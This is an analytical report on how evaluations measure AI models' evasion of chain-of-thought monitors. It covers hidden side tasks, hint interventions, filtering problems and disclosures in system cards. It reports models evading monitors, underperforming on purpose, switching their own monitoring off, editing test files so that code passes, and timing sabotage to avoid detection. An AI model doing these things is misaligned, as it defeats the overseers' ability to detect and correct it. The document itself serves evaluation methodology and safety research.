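The true odds of success are 8 to 12, or 0.67. Multiplying by 0.5 / 0.95 gives 0.35, which corresponds to a success rate of 26%. A labeller that missed half of the successes and half of the failures would report the correct rate, but from fewer runs. So a mediocre labeller whose mistakes are unrelated to skill at hiding can be more useful than a good one that mainly misses the best-hidden attempts.

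This can even make a rising success rate appear to fall. Suppose a later model evades the monitor in 14 of 20 attempts, but hides its reasoning so well that the labeller recognises only a tenth of those successes. On average the labeller finds 1.4 of the 14 successes and 5.7 of the 6 failures, so the measured success rate is about 20%. The true rate has risen from 40% to 70%, but the measured rate has fallen from 26% to 20%, and a developer would report that monitoring had improved.

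The problem is worst when the labeller and the monitor are the same model or very similar, because both then rely on much the same text and signs. In the extreme case, the labeller labels a run as an attempt exactly when the monitor flags it, so the conditional evasion rate is 0% for every model, however well it hides its reasoning.

A second labeller may catch some of what the first one missed, and a labeller who knows the side task has an advantage over a monitor that doesn't. But labellers can still miss successes, and to measure how many, a tester would need a set of attempts known to be successful from some source other than the transcript. The tester could plant disguised transcripts, but this would show only how well the labellers detect that kind of disguise.

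### Completed side tasks as evidence

The side task itself is one such source. If the required sentence is in the required file, the model put it there, whatever its chain of thought contains. A tester can therefore count every completed side task that the monitor missed as an evasion and use effort labels only for the rest. In the example with 20 attempts, the tester would find all 8 successes and 11.4 of the 12 failures, for a rate of about 41%.

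Like METR's main measure, this count ignores how hard the model tried to hide the task. Suppose there were also 5 runs in which the model did the side task in plain view and the monitor missed it. Counting by completion would give 13 evasions out of 24.4 runs, or 53%, while counting by visible effort would still give 26%. The true rate among genuine attempts lies between the two in this example. Reporting both rates would be more informative than reporting one, since a wide gap means that many evasions showed no visible effort. In those runs, the model may have disguised the task very well or the monitor may have missed something obvious, and rereading the transcripts is the only easy way to find out which.

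A model can also complete some side tasks by luck. For example, if the model has to report how many of seven numbers are odd, there are only eight possible answers. The tester can estimate the rate of lucky successes by checking how often the "right" result appears in runs where the model had no side task.

Other hidden tasks, such as doing badly on a test on purpose, leave nothing to check, so the tester can only compare groups of runs. If a model normally gets 80% of the questions right but gets 60% right when told to underperform discreetly, it probably got about a fifth of the questions wrong deliberately, though the tester can't establish which ones by labeling a single transcript.

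## Tests in which nobody asks the model to hide anything

Some tests never ask the model to hide anything, so it has no such instruction to refuse or follow half-heartedly. The tester gives the model an ordinary task, changes one detail of the prompt and checks whether the model's reasoning reveals the effect of that change.

OpenAI calls these intervention evaluations, one of three kinds in the suite of 13 evaluations it published in December 2025. In process evaluations, the model solves a problem with only a few known solutions, and the monitor has to work out which steps the model took. In outcome-property evaluations, the monitor has to predict something the tester can check in the output, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

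A hidden side task tests whether the monitor notices what a model did, whereas an intervention tests whether the monitor notices why the model did it. An intervention can also be harmless, so researchers can still use it on a model that never misbehaves in tests. OpenAI considers it an open question how well harmless tests predict real failures.

### How a hint reveals an influence

In a hypothetical example, a tester asks a model the same multiple-choice question 100 times, and the model answers B in 20 runs. The tester then adds a remark that a professor favours B, and the model answers B in 50 of 100 runs.

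The model might still have reached B without any help from the hint in 20 of those 50 runs. But the hint must have influenced the other 30, or 60% of the B answers:

minimum share influenced = (rate with hint − rate without hint) / rate with hint

The monitor reads the reasoning in the 50 runs and reports that the hint played a part in 24 of them, or 48%. OpenAI's method divides 48% by 60%, which gives a true positive rate of 80%. A result above 100% counts as 100%.

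The minimum can be much lower than the true share. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) describe a model that relies on a laboratory value for every diagnosis but could have got half of them right from other evidence. The value influenced every answer, but the formula gives 50%, so a monitor that detected only half of these influences would get a perfect score. A low score is therefore good evidence of failure if the influence was important enough to mention, but a perfect score is much weaker evidence of success.

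The tester also can't tell which 30 of the 50 answers were due to the hint. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, label individual runs anyway. They remove the randomness by having the model always choose its most likely next word, and count a run as relying on the hint if adding the hint changes the answer to the hinted one. Bürger and colleagues object that any change to a prompt can alter the reasoning, and therefore the answer, even when the model treats the new detail as irrelevant. On their view, testers can use an intervention to measure how often a monitor misses an influence, but not to decide which transcripts a labeller should reread.

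### OpenAI's score

A monitor that flags every run has a true positive rate of 100%, so OpenAI multiplies the true positive rate by the true negative rate, the share of runs without the property that the monitor correctly passes. If the monitor in the example passes 90% of the runs in which the hint had no influence, its score is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. A monitor that flags everything, or nothing, scores 0. Some papers, including the one by Van Deventer and colleagues, report the square root instead, which would be 0.85 here, so readers need to check which version a paper uses.

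A monitor that tossed a coin would score 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. According to Duzan and Cooper Stickland, OpenAI's suite gave overall scores of roughly 0.7 to 0.8. When their own prompts mentioned an irrelevant detail only in passing, the scores on their four tasks were 0.16, 0.49, 0.18 and 0.81. Two of these are below 0.25, but the monitor was still more informative than a coin. On the first task it detected about 16% of the influences, so a score of 0.16 suggests that it raised almost no false alarms. Multiplying the two rates produces a low score for a monitor that seldom flags anything, even if it is usually right when it does.

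Bürger and colleagues leave out the true negative rate because they don't think an intervention can supply reliable negatives. In runs without the hint, a monitor could get the right answer just by checking whether the reasoning mentions a hint. In runs with the hint where the model chose another answer, the hint may still have influenced it, for example by pushing it towards a different answer. They acknowledge that, without the true negative rate, a model that described every detail in the prompt as influential would get a perfect score.

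### Diagnoses with a missing reason

Researchers had known for years that a hint can change a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning. A common explanation was that the questions were so easy that the model settled on an answer internally and wrote its reasoning afterwards to justify it. If so, monitors should do better when the model needs to reason in writing to find the answer.

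Bürger and colleagues tested this on tasks that were hard to answer immediately. In one, the small open model Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about a patient. The researchers removed one fact at a time and measured how much less often the model reached the correct diagnosis. They kept only cases in which including the fact raised the success rate by more than 8 percentage points and the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without reasoning.

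A second model then read the reasoning and decided whether each fact had played a part in it. Just mentioning a fact didn't count, because models often begin by repeating everything in the patient's file. The researchers themselves labelled 498 examples across three tasks and agreed with the second model on 93% to 95% of them.

In the cases that passed the filter, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses on average. An entry called "query on thyroxine" (thyroxine is a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. These percentages don't apply to all of the model's diagnoses, since the filter had removed every case in which the fact made little difference.

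On another medical task, with 48 possible diagnoses, the model's reasoning also acknowledged the influence of age and sex much too rarely. The gaps for a family history of anaemia and for the host city in a task about Olympic athletes were too small to rule out chance.

The model might have reasoned in writing from other facts and used the patient's sex only at the end. To check, the researchers took reasoning the model had written without that fact and cut it off where the model had settled on an answer. They then inserted the fact, kept the reasoning fixed and measured how much the answer changed. The effect was only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore seems to work through the reasoning, even though the reasoning doesn't mention it.

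The paper gives several possible explanations, none of which requires the model to intend to hide anything. A fact might tilt many small steps towards one answer without the model ever discussing the fact itself. The model might use the fact implicitly, for instance by applying different normal ranges to men's and women's blood tests. Or it might reason about the fact internally and not write that part down.

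Bürger and colleagues expect the reasoning to become monitorable when a model has to spend many consecutive steps on the detail itself. Duzan and Cooper Stickland have some evidence for this. They replaced a single fact, such as an airline's poor treatment of its staff, with a chain of facts that the model had to find and connect to identify the airline. On one task, the monitor's detection rate rose from 12% to 51%, though it still missed about half of the influences.

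The thyroid results come from a small model, none of the models in the paper has more than 31 billion parameters, and the tasks are harmless. The results show that a monitor can miss an influence on an answer that needed written reasoning, but they don't show how often this happens with sabotage or in the largest models.

### Missed without being hidden

A tester who counted every influence the monitor missed as an evasion could wrongly conclude that models are better at hiding their reasoning when nobody has asked them to. Duzan and Cooper Stickland gave their models the same irrelevant details with and without an instruction to act on them secretly. With the instruction, the monitor detected 60% to 94% of the changes in behaviour, depending on the task. Without it, the detection rate was 41 to 46 percentage points lower on two of the four tasks, 11 points lower on a third and about the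 same on the fourth.

A developer can unintentionally make misses more common. On a task about everyday choices, the researchers added general guidance like a company might use to keep a model on topic. The irrelevant details still changed the model's choices, but detection fell from 16% to 5%, even though the prompt didn't ask the model to conceal anything.

An intervention can show that a detail changed the answers and that the reasoning often left it out, but not that the model could have reported the influence, let alone that it chose not to. The results should therefore list "missed" and "evaded" separately, and a case should count as "evaded" only if there is some evidence that the model tried to evade the monitor.

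Asking the model follow-up questions might help narrow down the cause. OpenAI tried asking, for example, whether the model had used the hint in a meaningful way. Such questions improved monitoring, especially when the monitor could read the reasoning behind the follow-up answer as well as the answer, though OpenAI describes these results as preliminary. If a model readily names the influence when asked, it could probably have named it the first time. But a correct reply doesn't prove this, because the model can also reread the prompt, notice the hint and guess.

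If deliberate omission caused most of the misses, models that control their reasoning well should fairly consistently be harder to monitor. Van Deventer and colleagues compared control and ease of monitoring across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on both the type of control and the monitoring test. Because they compared so few models, this is only weak evidence against deliberate omission as the main cause.

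### Different questions for different models

Intervention tests avoid refusals, but if a hint doesn't change the model's answer, the monitor has nothing to find. Testers therefore discard questions on which the hint has little effect, so the model's behaviour again determines which runs count.

Independent researchers ran OpenAI's hint test on three small versions of DeepSeek R1, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and measured what share of questions passed the filter. The table gives the averages.

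| Question set | Questions | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition maths) | 90 | 20% | 19% | 24% |
| GPQA (hard science) | 445 | 17% | 16% | 16% |
| MATH (maths problems) | 500 | 5% | 3% | 3% |

On MATH, this left only about 15 to 25 of the 500 questions. OpenAI's procedure drops a whole question set if fewer than 10% of its questions pass, so it would have dropped MATH for all three models.

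Chance also affected which questions passed. The researchers resampled each model's runs 100 times and applied the filter each time. Depending on the model, only 24 to 31 of the 445 GPQA questions passed every time, 252 to 289 never passed, and the rest passed only some of the time.

The models were also susceptible to hints on different questions. If each model's surviving GPQA questions were a random 16% of the set, two models would have about 11 surviving questions in common. On MATH, two models with a random 3% each would share fewer than one on average. The real overlap is probably larger, since some questions are likely to leave every model unsure. But the monitor's scores for two models can still come from largely different questions even when their survival rates are almost identical, as they are on GPQA.

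This is measured evidence of the problem that the earlier comparison of models A and B illustrated with invented numbers. MATH may have too few shared questions to support any ranking.

A looser filter keeps more questions but may make the score meaningless. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), which studies models that reuse the same layers several times, keeps every question with a measured effect above zero. If a hint raises the rate of B answers from 20% to 21%, the hint influenced at least 1 in 21 B answers. A monitor then gets a perfect true positive rate by flagging only 1 in 21 of them.

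The filter can also distort the score if the tester uses the same runs to filter and to score. Questions near the cut-off that pass tend to be those whose effect was overestimated. The inflated effect raises the minimum share influenced and makes the monitor look worse. Bürger and colleagues avoid this by choosing cases with one batch of 1,000 runs and scoring them with another. This takes a lot of computation. The thyroid task alone would have needed 23 million pieces of reasoning without a shortcut that discards unpromising cases early.

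Ferreira and colleagues tried to fix this problem through training. On maths problems, three of their models did worse when the prompt contained the correct answer, and one of them fell from 55.5% correct to 30.7%. The researchers therefore trained all of their models to use hints, after which accuracy with a hint was above 90%. They also saved versions from different stages of training so that they could compare models that relied on hints about equally often. This makes the comparison much fairer, but the results are for models trained to follow hints, and the original models might behave differently.

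### Valid solutions counted as cheating

Tests that check the output have a different weakness. In one of OpenAI's outcome-property tests, a model has to write a program that meets an impossible requirement, such as a length too short for any working solution. If the program passes every check, the tester concludes that the model cheated and that the monitor should have noticed.

But the tester can be wrong about whether a requirement is impossible. Testers set the limits by taking a known solution and reducing its length or running time by some factor. The independent researchers who measured the filter also recreated these tasks and gave them to DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For one problem, the known solution was 1,317 characters long and the "impossible" limit was 96, but the model found a valid solution of 93 characters.

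| Requirement | Runs | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|
| Very short program | 250 | 24 (9.6%) |
| Very short program, with a warning not to edit the checks | 250 | 10 (4.0%) |
| Very fast program | 125 | 24 (19.2%) |
| Very fast program, with the warning | 125 | 14 (11.2%) |

Under the test's rule, all 72 passing runs count as cheating. One of the researchers read them all and found that the 14 in the last row were valid solutions. A monitor that correctly flagged none of those 14 would have a true positive rate of 0% on them.

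Other runs were harder to classify. One task set a limit of 20 characters, although the known solution had 456. The model treated the limit as a mistake, raised it to 2,000 in the test file and wrote a working program. Whether this is cheating depends partly on whether the prompt had forbidden changes to the file. When the researchers counted only cheating without a good excuse, the monitor's score on the tasks about length rose by about 17 percentage points, even though the monitor and the transcripts were the same.

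One person did the sorting, and another model might produce a very different mix. The sorting still matters for hiding tests, because a completed side task is good evidence only if the check for it is sound. Looking for a certain sentence in a certain file leaves little room for error, much less than inferring misconduct from a result that supposedly had no honest explanation.

### Switching the monitor off

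*Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) reports 294 cases of a model disabling its own monitoring. The reasons were less sinister than the act, which looks like a clear attempt at evasion.

Researchers gave four models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, tools for reporting their own misbehaviour to an AI or human monitor, and tools for switching each monitor off. In one condition, using the tools was optional. In the others, the prompt required the model to use at least one of them or rewarded it for doing so.

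Of the 294 calls that switched monitoring off, 293 came from the conditions that required or rewarded tool use. In 83% of these runs, the off switch was the only tool the model used. The stated reasons were typically that the model had found no misbehaviour and that the task was simple, and none was an objection to oversight. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's stated reason was that switching off the AI monitor was the easiest way to meet the requirement without falsely accusing itself.

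When tool use was optional, the models made only one call to switch off monitoring in what should have been 1,200 runs (150 cases, four models and two sets of monitors). But they rarely used any of the tools in this condition, and they reported only about 16% of the cases in which a separate judge model had found misbehaviour. The comparison therefore supports the view that the requirement to use a tool caused the calls to switch off monitoring, but it doesn't show that the models welcomed monitoring.

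The stated reasons may also be wrong. In the tests for bias, the judge rated the misbehaviour as medium or high in 80% of the cases where a model had switched monitoring off, compared with 66% of all bias cases. Golchin and Wetter conclude that the claims of good behaviour were often false. In their main example, a 68-year-old asked how to invest an inheritance, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro recommended cautious investments suited to that age. The judge called this severe bias, but many human advisers would call it ordinary advice. The judge also had instructions to assume that a personal detail had influenced the answer if the two matched suspiciously well.

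Other results give better reason to doubt the models' explanations. When the models chose the AI monitor over a human one, they often said it was more efficient, although the tool descriptions didn't mention efficiency. When they could also choose between junior, senior and lead human monitors, they mostly chose the AI or the junior and almost never the lead. Golchin and Wetter interpret this as a preference for the most lenient monitor. But the models described nearly all of their misbehaviour as minor, so they might instead have thought it didn't need a senior person.

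A further test could help settle why the models switched their monitors off. The tester could still require the model to use a tool, but add a tool that does nothing. If the model then used that tool and left the monitor on, the requirement would explain most of the calls to switch it off. If the model still switched the monitor off, avoidance of monitoring would be a more plausible explanation.

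## What reports on released models say about attempts

Developers run tests like these before they release a model and publish the results in a document called a system card. OpenAI also published a short summary for GPT-6 Astra. This summary, *Safety overview* (2026), reports that the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and could sometimes get sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. The summary doesn't include evasion rates or counts of refusals, attempts or completed hidden tasks.

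OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has much more detail, and its tests use different denominators:

| What OpenAI told the model to do | Runs behind the rate | Result for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly sabotage a reconstruction of OpenAI's services during a coding task | Not stated in the text, but an evasion requires completed sabotage | Almost no evasions when a specialised monitor saw both reasoning and actions |
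| Attack a decoy server | Successful attacks | A monitor that read only the reasoning caught 100%, but substantially fewer once the prompt mentioned the monitor |
| Do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, without detection | Questions it normally got right but now got wrong | A monitor that read only the reasoning caught under 11% |
| Solve a hard maths problem secretly during a coding task | Not stated in the text | A monitor that saw everything always noticed the maths |

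The text doesn't give the number of refusals or genuine attempts for any of these tests. There may have been very few refusals, but a reader can't check.

OpenAI told two models to underperform secretly on 50 software tasks. Astra did so, and the monitor that read only its reasoning caught none of it. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no underperformance, so OpenAI rightly left out its catch rate, which would have had a denominator of zero. Reporting only the share of runs with undetected underperformance would have given Sol 0%, the best possible score. OpenAI doesn't say whether Sol refused, ignored the instruction, or tried and failed. Its evidence that Astra is better than Sol at underperforming secretly therefore comes from the questions about dangerous knowledge, where both models underperformed.

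Some of the new wrong answers on those questions may have been ordinary mistakes, since a model doesn't always give the same answer twice. But ordinary mistakes alone can't explain why the monitor caught less than 11% of the wrong answers. Even if half of them were ordinary mistakes and the monitor correctly flagged none of those, it would have caught less than 22% of the deliberate ones.

Not all of the misses involved hiding, though. OpenAI also ran the first layer of its production monitor on the same questions, and it caught almost none of either model's underperformance, even when the prompt hadn't asked for concealment. Those misses are evidence that the monitor was weak rather than that the model was skilful. On the software tasks, asking the model to evade detection did make a difference. The same monitor caught less than half of Astra's underperformance without that request and 2.1%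 with it.

### Failing to hide and failing the task

OpenAI concludes from the maths test that its models probably can't do complex reasoning while disguising it as something else. This is the most reassuring result in the card's section on monitoring, but the models behaved quite differently from one another on the test.

Astra solved the maths problems, and the monitor detected its reasoning every time. OpenAI had chosen problems that Astra needed written reasoning to solve, so the text contained reasoning for the monitor to find. Detection was also unusually easy because OpenAI had instructed the monitor to look for irrelevant maths.

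GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, a less capable relative of Astra, almost completely failed some problems that they usually solved when they had no other task. Perhaps these models couldn't do both tasks at once, couldn't do the maths without writing it down openly, or put little effort into the side task. Their failures are weaker evidence about the monitor than Astra's completed side tasks, and separate counts of attempts and successes would make that obvious.

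Even for Astra, the conclusion depends on whether it tried to disguise its reasoning. If it mostly did the maths openly, the test shows only that the monitor can find undisguised maths. Astra can shape its reasoning in other ways. In reasoning of moderate length, it followed 60.9% of instructions about how to write its chain of thought, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A monitor can also catch a model more often because the model is worse at hiding what it does, even if it tries just as hard. In one version of SHADE-Arena, both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol smuggled out the same confidential figures, but Astra usually put them somewhere more conspicuous. A monitor that saw only the models' actions therefore did better against Astra. OpenAI warns that this doesn't mean Astra was less intent on hiding them.

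### Refusals in other parts of the card

Elsewhere in the same card, OpenAI does adjust for refusals. Its tests of biological knowledge include questions that a model may decline to answer for safety reasons. OpenAI counts these refusals as correct answers to get a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

| Test | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct | OpenAI's warning threshold |
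|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Laboratory protocols | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |

The adjustment doesn't change the conclusion in either case, because Astra is above the first threshold without it and below the second with it. A hiding test could make the same adjustment by counting each refusal as an evasion.

The card also separates attempts from successes in a test of whether models attack a decoy server without being told to. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 59.6% of cases and succeeded in 53.0%. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna tried in 19.7% and succeeded in 9.9%. So Sol succeeded in about 89% of its attempts and Luna in about half. Although this test measures attempts to break in rather than attempts to hide reasoning, it shows that OpenAI can collect and publish both rates.

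### Anthropic's argument about covert capabilities

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low and refers to the company's August *Risk Report* (2026) for the reasons. The *Risk Report* gives these as a series of claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, though Anthropic acknowledges in a section on limitations that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes.

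Refusals could affect comparisons between Claude models. In Anthropic's tests of agents, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. If it also refused less often in a hiding test, that alone could raise its overall evasion rate.

In an earlier Anthropic test, Claude Mythos Preview completed the side task and evaded the monitor in about 4–5% of SHADE-Arena runs, compared with 0–3% for Opus 4.6, according to *Covert Capabilities*, part of an unofficial online summary of the model's April 2026 system card. Anthropic then tried prompts that told the model to attempt the side task only when it was confident of success. According to the same summary's page on SHADE-Arena, the model made fewer attempts and a larger share of them went undetected, but the prompts that worked on one benchmark didn't carry over to others.

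Which of these is worse depends on what the developer does after catching a model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model tries at all 100 opportunities and succeeds 5 times. With the selective prompt, it tries at only 10 of them and succeeds 4 times, so its success rate per opportunity falls from 5% to 4%. But if the developer would withdraw the model the first time it caught an attempt, the chance that the first attempt succeeds matters more, and that rises from 5% to 40%. A report giving only the rate per opportunity would make the model look slightly safer with the selective prompt.

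Anthropic has since released Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is still low. His complaint about the biological tests is that Anthropic should make clear what score would have crossed its threshold. Developers could also make clear what evasion rates would cross their thresholds, preferably before they run the test.

### A proposal for standard disclosures

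In a paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Davies and Bearman propose that developers let third parties see models' chains of thought and publish four indicators. Two of them, naturalness and faithfulness, describe the quality of the chain of thought. Faithfulness usually means how well the written reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. The other two, detection and uplift, describe how well monitoring works. Uplift here usually means how much a monitor gains from reading the reasoning.

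A review of what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind currently disclose found that none of the three covers all four indicators. But each indicator has been reported by at least one leading developer, so developers can't easily argue that any of them is impractical to publish.

None of the four is a count of attempts, so a developer could publish all of them and still leave a high detection rate ambiguous. Adding the counts would take little effort compared with running the tests, although someone would have to label the transcripts.

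### How a low evasion rate enters a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, describes several kinds. In an inability case, a developer argues that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe. In a control case, the developer argues that safeguards would stop it from causing one, and in a trustworthiness case, that it could cause one but reliably wouldn't choose to.

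His own proposal for chain-of-thought monitoring has two parts. The developer first shows that the model can't do a dangerous task without written reasoning, and then that a monitor would catch that reasoning. A low evasion rate is evidence for the second part, because it suggests that the model can't hide the reasoning and that the monitor would therefore raise the alarm in time. But if the rate is low because the model refused, it doesn't show that the model can't hide its reasoning. The developer might still use the refusals in a trustworthiness case, but would need reasons to expect the model to refuse in real use as well.

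For a control case, Schulz argues that testers must give the model all the help a prompt can provide, including explanations of the monitoring and suggested strategies. If any prompt lets the model evade the monitor, the developer has to assume that it can, because a widely used model will probably encounter such advice eventually. So if nine prompts produce no evasions and a tenth produces a 20% evasion rate, the relevant figure is 20%, not the 2% average. A trustworthiness case can be less strict, because the monitor only has to work during testing.

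Both parts are harder to defend for Astra than for its predecessor. OpenAI reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute measured how hard a maths problem Astra could solve without written reasoning. Astra's 50% time horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. The institute also found that Astra was much better at controlling its chain of thought, but it didn't test whether Astra evades monitors and makes no claim about that.

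In its argument for releasing Astra, OpenAI calls the model's alignment the main lever for avoiding harm and treats monitoring as an extra layer. This argument is closer to a trustworthiness case than to a control case. The evasion results therefore matter less to the release decision than they would if monitoring were the main safeguard.

### Models that fail on purpose

A model that recognises a test could pretend it can't hide its reasoning. Schulz thinks this deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, might be a critical weakness in a safety case. In October 2025 he wrote that models might already be able to sabotage every stage of an evasion test except the last, in which the tester trains the model to evade the monitor. Even in that stage, a model could avoid trying the behaviour that training would reward.

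Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could time harmful actions strategically, but doubted the result because it had little confidence that it had brought out the model's best performance. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, similarly recommends being very sceptical when a model fails such a test, because it has an incentive to fail, and assuming that future models have the ability.

OpenAI concludes that it would probably be unable to catch Astra reliably if the model tried to underperform in secret. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for deception, found mentions of being tested in the model's reasoning in 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest.

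Sorting runs by effort doesn't solve this problem, because a well-acted failure looks like a genuine failed attempt and is credited to the monitor. But sandbagging can only make a model look worse at hiding than it is. Astra's successful evasions are therefore still good evidence that it can evade a monitor, but its failure to hide the maths is weaker evidence that it lacks that ability. Nothing in particular suggests that Astra faked that failure, and a model that wanted to seem harmless would presumably have failed the other evasion tests too.

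Schulz outlines an alternative that measures how quickly a model learns to hide its reasoning instead of how well it does so when asked. A model that has never learned to do this should need a lot of training the first time and much less the second time, when the subject is different. If the first round is about as quick as the second, the model could probably hide its reasoning before the training. To make it harder for the model to fail on purpose, the tester trains a fresh copy on examples of successful hiding, so the copy doesn't have to discover them by trial and error.

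Nobody had tested this method when Schulz proposed it. Both rounds would also take about equally long if nothing learned on the first subject helped with the second, so Schulz would start with models that presumably lack the skill and check that the second round is faster for them. Even if the method works, it would show whether a model has the skill, not how often a given monitor would miss it, so a developer would still need an evasion rate.

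### What a report should include

The following list is a recommendation drawn from the evidence above and isn't an existing standard. A developer that publishes results from a hiding test should give:

- **Counts for every class of run.** These include refusals, token attempts, genuine attempts, runs with no sign of an attempt, blocked runs and unclear ones. For each class, the report should show how many side tasks the model completed, how many runs the monitor flagged and how many it couldn't read.
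- **Overall and conditional evasion rates, with intervals.** Each rate needs its denominator next to it, along with the monitor's false positive rate and what the monitor could see. If refusals are common, the report should add the rate with every refusal counted as an evasion.
- **The labelling rule.** Readers need the definition of a genuine attempt, who or what applied it, and how often independent labellers agreed.
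- **Results by task and by prompt.** Averages can conceal the tasks a model never attempted and the one prompt that got it past the monitor.
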